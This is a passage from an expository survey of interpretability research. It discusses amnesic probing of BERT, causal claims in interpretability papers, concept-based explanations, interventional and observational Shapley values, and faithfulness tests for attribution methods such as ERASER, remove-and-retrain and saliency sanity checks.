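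A counterfactual test can also miss a cause. Suppose two units each push strongly enough towards "good" to determine the answer alone. Switching off either one doesn't change the answer, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that this leads researchers to overlook some causes.

Mueller, one of Joshi's co-authors, also points out that counterfactual dependence in networks generally doesn't carry over from one step to the next. Changing a word in the review might lower an activation from 3 to 2, while the answer changes only if the activation falls below 1. Setting the activation to 0 would then change the answer, but changing the word would not. A researcher who tests each step separately could therefore wrongly conclude that this change to the word affects the answer.

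### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used interventions to test whether a model depends on the information a probe can read. They removed a property from the activations of the language model BERT and measured how much worse it became at predicting words.

They first trained a linear classifier to read the property and removed the directions it relied on. They then trained another classifier on what was left, and repeated this until a new classifier did no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. If $v$ is a single direction of length 1, removing it changes the activations $h$ to

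$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

In the toy networks, the stripe direction is (0.8, 0.6). The first striped photograph, at (5, 4), scores 6.4 along it, so the removal gives

$$(5 - 6.4 \times 0.8,\; 4 - 6.4 \times 0.6) = (-0.12,\; 0.16)$$

The plain version of the photograph, at (1, 1), ends up at the same point, so the two become indistinguishable. Network A's "zebra" scores for them, which were 9 and 2, both fall to 0.04. Network B's scores both stay at −1.

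BERT's activation vectors have 768 entries, and removing some properties meant removing hundreds of directions. Removing that many could damage the model regardless of what the directions represented, so Elazar and colleagues also removed equal numbers of random directions. In the main experiment, the input included the words BERT had to predict, and BERT got about 94% of them right before any directions were removed.

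| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy without random directions | Word accuracy without the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
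| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The probes detected the start and end of phrases fairly well, but removing this information didn't make BERT's predictions worse, while removing information about parts of speech did. Elazar and colleagues concluded that a probe's accuracy doesn't correlate with how important the property is for the task. They print the rank correlation as 8.5, but a rank correlation must be between −1 and 1. The values in the table give about −0.09.

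The lack of correlation depends partly on how we measure ease of decoding. The named-entity probe had the highest accuracy, but always guessing the most common label was almost as accurate. If we instead rank the properties by how far the probe beat guessing, the correlation with the loss of word accuracy is about 0.77. Neither figure means much with only six properties, especially since the number of removed directions ranged from 22 to 738. For this reason, Elazar and colleagues make no claims about the properties' relative importance.

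The phrase boundaries are stronger evidence, because one clear case is enough to show that a model need not depend on information a probe can detect. But the main experiment tested only the last layer, and the method removes only information that a linear classifier can detect. In a separate experiment that hid the target words from BERT, removing phrase boundary information from some middle layers made its predictions worse, so the model may use this information before the last layer.

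When the words were hidden, the effect of removal also varied widely between parts of speech. Removing information about the broad part of speech lowered BERT's overall accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, compared with 54.6% after random removal. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In one example, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate". Layer 3 was among the layers where removal did the most harm, although probes could identify parts of speech accurately only in the later layers.

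More precise methods of removal have since changed some of these results. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with visible words for three of the properties. Mean projection takes the average activations for each label, subtracts the average for all the other labels, and removes the resulting direction. For grammatical relations, it removed 41 directions, compared with 779 when they reran the original method. LEACE, which is more elaborate, provably removes all the information a linear classifier could use. The figures in brackets in the table are the results of removing the same number of random directions.

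| Property removed | Word accuracy, original method | Word accuracy, mean projection | Word accuracy, LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the properties, so these results gave no evidence that BERT used those properties. With the newer methods, targeted removal did more damage in every case. This still supports the conclusion that BERT uses parts of speech, but the effect is much smaller than Elazar and colleagues reported. For the broad part of speech, the loss was 7 or 4 percentage points, compared with 32 originally.

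"Removing part of speech" thus covers several interventions, each of which changes the activations differently. Part of the measured effect may come from other information that the method removes. Researchers who report the effect of removing a concept also need to say how they removed it.

### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers often describe their results in stronger causal terms than the evidence supports. The first three rows below come from the paper's main comparison between what researchers often want to claim and what their methods can show. The last two come from its guide for classifying published claims. A circuit is a group of components that together perform a task.

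| Method | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | The features are the model's one true set of concepts (counterfactual) | A sparse set of features reconstructs the activations well (association) |
| Automatic feature descriptions | The feature stands for the concept in its description (counterfactual) | The description predicts when the feature is active (association) |
| Circuit discovery | This circuit is a key cause of the behaviour (counterfactual) | Disabling it changes the behaviour on the tested prompts (intervention) |
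| Probe | The model encodes the concept (counterfactual) | A classifier can read the concept (association) |
| Adding a vector | The vector controls the concept (counterfactual) | Adding it changes the output (intervention) |

Moving to a higher level doesn't guarantee that an explanation is identifiable. For that, the evidence must rule out its competitors, or at least narrow them down to a group of equivalent explanations. If every negative film review is about a horror film and every positive one about a comedy, nobody can tell from the reviews whether the right explanation is sentiment or genre, just as with the stripes and the dry grass. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Similarly, a positive review of a horror film would help separate sentiment from genre.

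Similarly, finding one circuit does not show that it is the only one. Even if changing some components is enough to change the output, changing others might also change it. The model might also produce the original output without the circuit. Joshi and colleagues follow earlier work in recommending that researchers test both whether a circuit is enough to produce a behaviour and whether the behaviour disappears without it.

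They ask researchers to specify the quantity they want to measure, the interventions they will use, and the explanations they can't distinguish with their evidence. For the film reviews, the quantity might be the average change in the probability of "good" when the researcher adds $v$ at layer 12. A claim about this change is more modest than "the model represents sentiment", but another researcher could check it.

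To find out how common the mismatch is, Joshi and colleagues classified 186 claims from 50 papers. For 53.5% of the 185 claims they could score, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. Most of these claims were one level too high, but 12.4% of all scored claims were two levels too high. The problem was as common in the body of the papers as in their abstracts.

This figure depends heavily on how Joshi and colleagues classified words. They counted "encodes" and "represents" as counterfactual, although many people use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can read the information. Harding's criteria for saying that a network represents a property require evidence that the network uses it, which an intervention can provide. The classification also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". When the researchers reclassified some of the more conventional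 phrases, the share fell to 47%.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the original classification. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then repeated it and agreed only moderately about the level of the claims (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Joshi and colleagues call the study a pilot and say it measures how readers might interpret a claim, not whether the findings are wrong. The study supports the modest conclusion that the field's causal vocabulary is ambiguous.

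Their own paper contains a mistake of the kind it warns about. An appendix cites Elazar and colleagues as showing that removing part-of-speech information had minimal effect on BERT, but that study reported a large effect. Phrase boundaries would have been the right example. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found smaller but not negligible effects.

*Position* also uses "counterfactual" in two senses. The main text defines a counterfactual as a claim about the same case under a different intervention, and treats the transfer of results to new cases as a separate problem. But an abstract of the paper published by ICML, a machine-learning conference, describes counterfactuals as "predictions of behaviour on unseen examples". Knowing what the model would have written about one review under a different intervention doesn't tell us what it will write about the next, and a researcher might predict new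 answers accurately without being able to say why the model gave any of them.

Some researchers reject the demand for identifiability. Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that interpretability researchers should choose measurable tasks that stand in for their ultimate goals, and judge methods by how well they do on those tasks. On this view, a vector that reliably changes the sentiment of a model's output is useful whether or not it is the variable the model itself uses to represent sentiment. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would fail on the real goal. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoder features, which failed when the data changed.

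But researchers can discover such a failure by testing the probe on different data, without a theory of identifiability. The theory would add more if it could predict which changes in the data will cause a method to fail. Joshi and colleagues think it can, but acknowledge that this still has to be tested.

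## Explaining the model or explaining the world it models

A network that forecasts rain from barometer readings will change its forecast if someone types in a lower reading, without affecting the weather. Changing the input can help explain the forecast, but explaining the rain requires describing what happens when the weather itself changes. The two explanations are easy to confuse because "low pressure" can mean either a number in the computer or the state of the air outside.

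Concept-based explanations carry the same risk. "Zebra, because of the stripes" may describe how a classifier works or how zebras differ from horses. Holmberg and colleagues found this ambiguity in their review of papers that link internal representations to human concepts.

### A review of nine papers

Holmberg and colleagues searched four databases for work published between 2018 and September 2021. The title, abstract or keywords had to contain "neural network" or "deep learning", and also had to contain "understandable" within three words before "concept". They found 13 relevant papers and kept nine after removing work on mathematical rather than human understanding. Seven examined internal representations directly, and two started from attributions over the input.

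The sample is small and depends heavily on one phrase. It doesn't include the paper that introduced concept activation vectors, although six of its nine papers mention the method. The review can therefore show how some researchers reason about explanations, but not how common that reasoning is.

Holmberg and colleagues sorted the papers by Pearl's three levels and by five categories from Overton's 2012 doctoral thesis on scientific explanation. The flagpole and its shadow can illustrate the categories:

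- **Theory:** light travels in straight lines.
- **Model:** the pole, its shadow and a ray of sunlight form a right-angled triangle.
- **Kind:** flagpoles in general.
- **Entity:** this particular flagpole.
- **Data:** the measured length of its shadow.

An explanation uses a theory, a model, a kind or an entity to account for the data. The table shows what Holmberg and colleagues found for each combination. Some papers appear more than once.

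| | Theory and data | Model and data | Kind and data | Entity and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | – | – | Alternative treatments in health records | – |
| Intervention | – | Decision trees and logical rules that imitate a network | Typical and atypical images of a concept; decisions related to chosen concepts | – |
| Association | – | Similarities between human and network decisions; necessary and sufficient parts of an image | Images typical of a concept | – |

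Seven of the twelve cells are empty. No paper used a theory, which fits the view of Holmberg and colleagues that a network learns from examples and labels rather than from a theory of its subject. The entity column is empty because none of the nine papers trained a network to recognise individuals, though a network could learn to tell one zebra from another by a scar or a patch of blurred stripes.

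Holmberg and colleagues place six of the nine papers in the model column of their table, even though they hold that a trained network isn't a model in Overton's sense, because no theory justifies it. One of those papers fits a decision tree to show why a network labels a picture "coast" rather than "mountain". Unlike the triangle, which models the flagpole and its shadow, the tree models the network rather than coasts. The table therefore contains the ambiguity that the review set out to describe.

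Holmberg (2022), in *Towards Benchmarking Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, goes further and concludes that a neural network can't produce a scientifically valid explanation, because it has no falsifiable theory that allows deduction. This may be right about explanations of coasts or zebras, but researchers can still form a theory about the network, such as that it relies on grass, and try to refute it.

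### What the explanations were for

Holmberg and colleagues describe the ambiguity in two ways. They contrast understanding the model with having explanations that people can act on where they use it, and elsewhere with understanding the domain. These contrasts differ because people can act on an explanation without understanding the domain. For example, a zoologist who learns that a classifier relies on grass can decide to check every photograph taken in snow without learning anything about zebras.

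They find that the ambiguity matters less when the expert and the network have much the same evidence. In medical imaging, a radiologist and a network both identify what the same scan shows, so the region the network relied on may also be evidence about the patient. Holmberg contrasts this with searching the internet for pictures of "freedom", where an image captures very little of what people mean by the word.

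User studies could help show which goal an explanation achieves, but Holmberg and colleagues found few, and those were limited. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019), which presents a method that clusters image patches, includes one. Thirty people described clusters in one word, and on average just over half chose the most common word or a synonym. This suggests that many clusters had a recognisable meaning, but it doesn't show whether the participants understood the network, or anything in the pictures, any better afterwards.

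Holmberg later tested several kinds of attribution map on ten participants, using photographs of animals and headgear. The network labelled a horse "Great Dane", and two participants used the maps to work out that the network had no "horse" category, which they could do only because they could already recognise a horse.

### Contrasting images and real interventions

Holmberg and colleagues count displays of typical and atypical images as intervention, and argue that an expert can use the contrast to construct a "what if" explanation. For example, a system might show a dermatologist skin lesions that match a concept well next to others that match it poorly. But displaying these images doesn't set any property to a new value. Lesions that match "irregular border" poorly may also be smaller or paler, and the display can't show which difference matters to the network. The contrast can suggest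 a hypothesis, but someone would then have to test it by changing one property at a time.

Two papers that they place under association in fact report interventions. Ghorbani and colleagues deleted image patches belonging to the five most important concepts, and the network then misclassified more than 80% of the images it had got right. They also pasted patches of important concepts at random positions on a blank background. For 20 of the 100 classes they studied, including "zebra", the network gave the expected label to more than 80% of these images. Wang, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretations*, set pixels to a fixed value such as black and recorded how the network's score changed.

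A third paper does belong under intervention, but the review by Holmberg and colleagues cites the wrong work for it. They describe a network that classified scenes such as bedrooms, airfields and libraries, and related them to seven concepts such as "bed", "book" and "aeroplane". They cite this as "Chen et al. 2020", but the paper in their reference list, by Hugh Chen and others, contains no such experiment. The description fits *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), in which Chen, Bei and Rudin trained a network with seven everyday concepts assigned to separate axes and tested it on scenes of this kind.

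Chen, Bei and Rudin measured a concept's importance by shuffling the values on its axis among the test images, so that a picture of an airfield might receive the "aeroplane" value of a bedroom. They divided the network's loss (a measure of its error) after shuffling by its loss before. If shuffling raises the loss from 0.2 to 0.5, the concept's importance is 2.5. An importance of 1 means the concept contributed nothing. "Aeroplane" mattered much more for "airfield" than unrelated concepts did, and scored about 1 for "bedroom". This is an intervention because the researchers themselves changed the values. Holmberg and colleagues instead cite the paper's typical images and its use of chosen concepts, which wouldn't be enough to make it an intervention.

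The single entry in the counterfactual row is also doubtful. Holmberg and colleagues chose an example about health records because they think counterfactuals require data collected over time. Pearl's definition requires only the same case with something changed, so a single photograph can be enough. A patient's records over time may help, but they don't reveal every unrecorded fact that affected the outcome. A network trained on such records might predict that a woman would have recovered faster on a different antibiotic and be wrong about her.

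This problem underlies another claim in the review, that a trained network can be used to answer only the question "What if I see?", because it has learned only associations between data and labels. The claim is a reasonable warning about causes in the world. We can know that low barometer readings usually come before rain without knowing what would happen if someone turned the needle by hand. But researchers can intervene on the network itself as often as they like by changing a pixel or an activation and running it again.

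Holmberg and colleagues come close to this distinction when they warn that the interventional and counterfactual explanations in their table are valid only for the model in isolation. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) makes it explicit by separating the true features of an object from the numbers fed into the algorithm. The two normally agree, but an experimenter can change the numbers without changing the object. The numbers cause the algorithm's output even when the causation is reversed in the world. For example, falling air pressure makes a barometer reading drop, but in the computer the reading determines the network's prediction of pressure or rain.

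### Two Shapley explanations of one output

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), which the reference list names by mistake, happens to address the review's main question. It is about how to calculate Shapley values, the credits that SHAP assigns to a model's inputs. SHAP reveals the inputs one at a time and can fill in those it hasn't yet revealed in two ways.

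The interventional version draws the missing values from the whole dataset, while the observational version draws them only from cases that share the revealed values. If a person's height is 2 metres and their weight is still hidden, the interventional version may fill in the weight of someone much shorter, but the observational version uses the weights of people who are 2 metres tall.

An example from Janzing and colleagues shows how much this can matter. A model has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and simply outputs the first:

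$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$$

In the data, the inputs are always equal, and both are 0 in half of the cases and 1 in the other half. We want to explain the output for the input (1, 1). The model outputs 1 here, and its average output is 0.5, so the two credits must add up to 0.5.

| Inputs revealed | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, observational |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only $x_1 = 1$ | 1 | 1 |
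| Only $x_2 = 1$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when $x_2$ is revealed alone. The interventional version still draws $x_1$ from all the data, so its expected output is 0.5. The observational version uses only the cases in which $x_2$ is 1, and $x_1$ is also 1 in all of them, so its expected output is 1.

SHAP then averages each input's contribution over the two possible orders. In the interventional version, revealing $x_1$ raises the expected output by 0.5 in either order, and revealing $x_2$ never changes it:

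$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[(1-0.5)+(1-0.5)\big]=0.5$$

$$\phi_2=\tfrac12\big[(0.5-0.5)+(1-1)\big]=0$$

In the observational version, whichever input comes first raises the expected output to 1, and the other adds nothing:

$$\phi_1=\phi_2=\tfrac12\big[(1-0.5)+(1-1)\big]=0.25$$

The interventional credits show which inputs would change the model's output if someone set them, and only $x_1$ would. The observational credits show which inputs help someone predict the output. Either input works equally well for this, because knowing one reveals the other. Neither set of credits shows whether $x_1$ and $x_2$ have any effect in the world.

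Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the right one for explaining a model, since an input that the model ignores shouldn't receive credit. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the observational version, but their software used the interventional version as an approximation because the observational one was hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP should have been defined with the version the software used.

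However, the interventional version may run the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, such as (1, 0) in this example or the height of a tall adult with the weight of a small child. This does no harm when the model ignores one of the inputs. But a complex network may produce strange outputs for an impossible combination, and the credits would then partly describe behaviour that never occurs on real inputs.

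Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and observational explanations depends on the purpose. In one test, they trained a linear model on people's age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement to predict who would die within five years. The interventional explanation gave no credit to body mass index, which the model didn't use, but the observational one did, because body mass index is correlated with the model's inputs. An observational explanation could help someone check whether a model that excludes a sensitive characteristic, such as ethnicity, still depends on information that reveals it. However, it would mislead someone who asked what the model had used.

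Chen and colleagues prefer interventional Shapley values for a person who wants to know why a bank's model refused them a loan. They trained a model on real loan data, ranked each applicant's features by both interventional and observational Shapley values, and replaced up to ten of the highest-ranked features with the average for all applicants. The predicted risk of default fell much more when they used the interventional ranking than the observational one.

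This result follows largely from the arithmetic. For the linear part of such a model, the interventional credit of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$$

where $\beta_i$ is the feature's weight, $x_i$ the applicant's value and $\mu_i$ the average. Replacing $x_i$ with $\mu_i$ lowers the score by exactly this amount, so the ranking had to do well on this test. The experiment also changed only the numbers given to the model. An applicant can't become younger, and closing a bank account might improve the score without making the applicant any more likely to repay.

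Chen and colleagues prefer the observational version for research into nature. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and trained a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to use only a few inputs from any correlated group. The observational version ranked more of the 40 genes near the top than the interventional version did. They got a similar improvement by using interventional credits with a different linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Training that model took seconds, while the observational calculation took six hours.

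The observational version did better here because it spread credit across correlated genes. If two genes always have the same value, Lasso may pick the one that has no effect on the drug response. Crediting both keeps the real cause on the list, which helps a biologist who plans to test the candidates in a laboratory. But the data can't determine which gene is the cause, so an explanation that is "true to the data" may still be wrong about the mechanism. Chen and colleagues knew which genes mattered only because they had simulated the response.

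### Jerseys, poles and asthma

Players' jerseys scored higher than the ball for the class "basketball". When Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 of the training photographs for that class, they saw a jersey in 48. An explanation that cites the jerseys is therefore informative about the network, and probably also about its training photographs. It would be a false account of basketball, since people can play without jerseys but not without a ball.

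Ghorbani and colleagues blur this distinction in their definition of importance. They call a concept important if the network needs it to classify an image correctly, and say that in image data the object is necessary but the background colour isn't. People would like a classifier to work that way, but the method has to test whether a particular network does, and the jersey example suggests that it may not.

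Wang and colleagues imagine a network that has learned to recognise stop signs partly by their poles. If the pole is necessary for the label, the network will miss a stop sign on a wall. If the pole is sufficient, the network will label any bare pole a stop sign. They consider a missed sign more dangerous, so a developer would want to know which kind of dependence the network has. An attribution score alone doesn't show this.

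To test necessity, they delete the pixels with the highest attributions first and measure how quickly the score falls. To test sufficiency, they add those pixels first to a blank image and measure how quickly the score rises. The sufficiency test can catch inputs that the necessity test misses, such as when either of two inputs alone is enough to produce the output. On 9,600 images, Grad-CAM did relatively well at finding sufficient pixels and DeepLIFT at finding necessary ones, but no method was best at both.

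These tests concern what the network needs to produce a label. Holmberg and colleagues mention a case from the same paper in which the rocks under a Komodo dragon seemed necessary for the network to recognise it, although the animal would still be a Komodo dragon on sand. The review discusses the stop sign next to the basketball result without making clear that the stop sign is hypothetical.

A medical case shows why the difference can be dangerous. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Caruana and colleagues recounted in 2015 that one model learned the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk. This pattern in the records was real, but it arose because doctors knew asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which improved their chances.

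"Low risk, because the patient has asthma" would therefore be a faithful explanation of that system's output, and the data supported it. Asthma may have lowered the risk indirectly, by getting patients better treatment. But if a hospital had used the prediction to decide who could go home, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that kept their death rate low. In Woodward's terms, the relation between asthma and low risk wasn't invariant under the intervention the model was supposed to guide. More records from the same hospital would only have made the rule look more certain.

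### Evidence that links the model to the world

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that a lack of independent evidence connecting a model to the thing people want to understand limits their understanding more than the model's complexity does. She calls this lack of evidence "link uncertainty."

One of her examples is a network that classifies skin lesions. Dermatologists already have good evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to cancer, so the network's success can add to their understanding even if they don't know every step of its computation. She contrasts this with a network that guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Its developers connected the result to a theory about prenatal hormones, but the evidence for that connection was weak. The network might instead have picked up differences in grooming or in how people photograph themselves.

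On this view, the pneumonia system failed because of how its rule related to the world. The rule was short, and researchers could see exactly what it did. But they needed outside knowledge about asthma and hospital practice to see that it didn't describe how dangerous the disease was. Even a faithful explanation of the model couldn't have provided that knowledge.

Räz and the philosopher Claus Beisbart have replied that a poor understanding of networks limits what people can understand with them. The jersey example gives this some support. Someone who knew only that the network recognised basketball accurately might look for evidence about balls and hoops, and would be checking the wrong link because the network relied on jerseys. Sullivan seems right that knowing how a model works isn't enough to understand its subject, but people often need to know what the model relies on before they can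 tell which evidence to look for.

Holmberg and colleagues also propose bringing in knowledge from outside the network, by having an expert use the concepts found in it to form theories and hypotheses about the domain and then try to refute them. This is easiest where tests take little effort. Chess players can try out a concept from AlphaZero on the board, under known rules. Testing the leukaemia genes would take more work, because researchers would have to change the activity of each candidate gene and measure how cells respond to the drug.

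Experts are also more likely to notice a false rule when it contradicts something they already know. Doctors found the asthma rule suspicious because they knew asthma was dangerous. If the same records had produced a false rule about an obscure blood marker, doctors might have had no reason to question it.

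## Faithfulness to the model

Researchers knew that the pneumonia system used its rule about asthma because they could read the rule in the model. Nobody can read a rule in the weights of a neural network, so researchers have to check an explanation of its output against its computation in some other way. Asking people whether the explanation sounds right is easier, but it may not show whether the explanation matches the computation.

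### Why approval is the wrong test

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues against assuming that a convincing explanation is faithful. It defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing people find it. A program that learns to write explanations from human examples will probably write convincing ones, but nothing in its training makes them depend on the model whose decisions they describe.

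Suppose again that a classifier relies on dry grass to recognize zebras. If an explanation says it chose "zebra" because of the stripes, that explanation is plausible but unfaithful. The faithful explanation, that the bottom of the picture is yellowish brown, sounds implausible. Most people would rate the first explanation higher, so a developer who chose an explanation method by such ratings would discard the method that had found the fault.

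Jacovi and Goldberg also argue, more generally, that people who could judge whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and so wouldn't need the explanation. They reject evaluating explanations against correct answers or evidence that people supply, because these reflect what the model should do. When a model gets an answer wrong, a faithful explanation may have to cite irrelevant evidence.

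This rules out approval as a measure, but not every use of human knowledge. In their experiment with captions, Kim and colleagues separately estimated how much each network relied on the caption, so they could compare the attribution maps with that estimate instead of their own expectations.

Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights never showed what the model relied on. In court, a judge might take a convincing explanation of a defendant's risk score as the model's real reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a follow-up, calls the pursuit of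 plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation method to be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will be wrong about some inputs. Critics can nearly always find such an input, but one counterexample doesn't show whether the method is good enough for a particular use. They want to measure faithfulness by degrees, and the degree may differ between models, tasks or kinds of input. If a classifier used stripes in close-ups and grass in distant shots, the explanation "because of the stripes" would be faithful only for the close-ups. They leave open how to measure the degree.

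### Removing the evidence, or keeping nothing else

Wang and colleagues tested attribution maps by deleting the highlighted pixels or by showing the network only those. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two similar scores for highlighted words in a text. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its chosen label for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted words:

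$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence drops when the highlighted words are removed, and it should be high. Sufficiency is how much the confidence drops when only the highlighted words are kept, and it should be low. Suppose a model is 90% confident that "The plot is thin, but I laughed all the way through" is positive, and the explanation highlights "laughed". If the model's confidence is 50% without that word and 80% with only that word, comprehensiveness is 0.4 and sufficiency is 0.1.

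DeYoung and colleagues also asked people to mark the words that supported each label, which let them compare plausibility with the two scores. The table shows their results for film reviews. Each score is an average over highlights ranging from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

| How the method ranks words | Agreement with people (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
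|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| At random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention weights, which the model itself uses to combine information from different words, agreed best with people but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three real methods. LIME agreed with people barely more than random choices but scored best on both tests of faithfulness. On two of the seven datasets, though, LIME came first on all three measures. LIME has an advantage in the faithfulness tests because it chooses words by deleting words, much as the tests do.

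### Inputs unlike anything in training

A model may fail on a review with half its words missing, or a photograph with most of its pixels greyed out, simply because its training data contained nothing like them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with an average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the pictures, and the original network must have failed largely because they were unfamiliar.

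Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a test called remove and retrain. It erases the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest from every training and test picture, trains a new network on the altered pictures, and compares its accuracy with that of a network trained after random erasure. Gradients and two other basic methods identified important pixels no better than chance. Two methods that combine the estimates from many noisy copies of a picture did much better.

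However, the test measures a different network from the one that needs explaining, as *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) notes. If someone erases the grass from every photograph and retrains the zebra classifier, the new network may learn to use stripes and do just as well. The test would then rate grass as unimportant, although the original network depended on it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that duplicated information can hide a feature's importance, and recommend erasing increasingly large shares of the picture to detect this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still considers the test one of the more defensible ones, even though every measurement requires retraining a network.

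Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think that the usual objection needs a better argument. If a particular model's confidence drops when words are deleted, the deletion plainly caused the drop. The problem, in their view, is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model has learned, but its output on inputs unlike its training data depends heavily on arbitrary factors such as its random starting weights. Suppose a model has learned to classify single words as positive or negative, and a test replaces a word with a blank symbol. The model has never learned anything about the blank, yet its response to it serves as the neutral baseline.

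Their remedy is to also train the model on a damaged copy of every text, which keeps only 5% to 50% of the words and has the same label. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. Texts with words deleted later then resemble the training data, but the remedy can't help anyone who has to explain an existing model.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how badly the scores can fail to measure what they are meant to. They added a detector to a film-review classifier to recognise reviews with their highlighted words removed. For those reviews, the system set its confidence in the original label to zero. The comprehensiveness of attention-based highlights rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and highlights for complete reviews stayed the same. With the detector, even random highlights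 scored 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME achieved without it.

Few developers would build such a system except to make this point, but it shows that comprehensiveness depends on behaviour that may never occur in normal use. Comparing a method with random deletions controls for part of the problem, because random deletions also produce strange inputs. But one method's deletions may produce stranger inputs than another's, and the scores don't measure that difference.

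### Randomising the weights

Another test changes the network instead of the input. If an explanation describes what a network has learned, replacing the learned weights with random ones should change the explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomized the weights of several image networks layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the attribution maps before and after.

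Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the researchers randomised the model's layers. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back to the pixels, produced almost the same map however many layers they randomised. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. For integrated gradients, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of a bird stayed visible after they had randomised several groups of layers, but the correlation between the maps' signed scores fell to zero almost at once.

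In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it. Such maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks boundaries between light and dark without using a trained model.

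Selvaraju and colleagues used the combined method, Guided Grad-CAM, to highlight the stripes of a "tiger cat". An edge detector would highlight them too, so the stripes may appear in such a map because they are in the photograph, whether or not the network uses them.

Whether a method fails the test may also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps for trained and random networks looked different. When an image contains a single object on a plain background, a good map and a useless one may both show the object's outline. The original result gives reason to distrust these maps on ordinary photographs, but it doesn't prove that guided backpropagation ignores the network.

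Passing the test proves even less, since an explanation can change with the weights and still be wrong. The test is valuable because an explanation can fail it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) likewise requires that any check on the descriptions these autoencoders produce be able to refute them.

### Faithfulness defined by prediction

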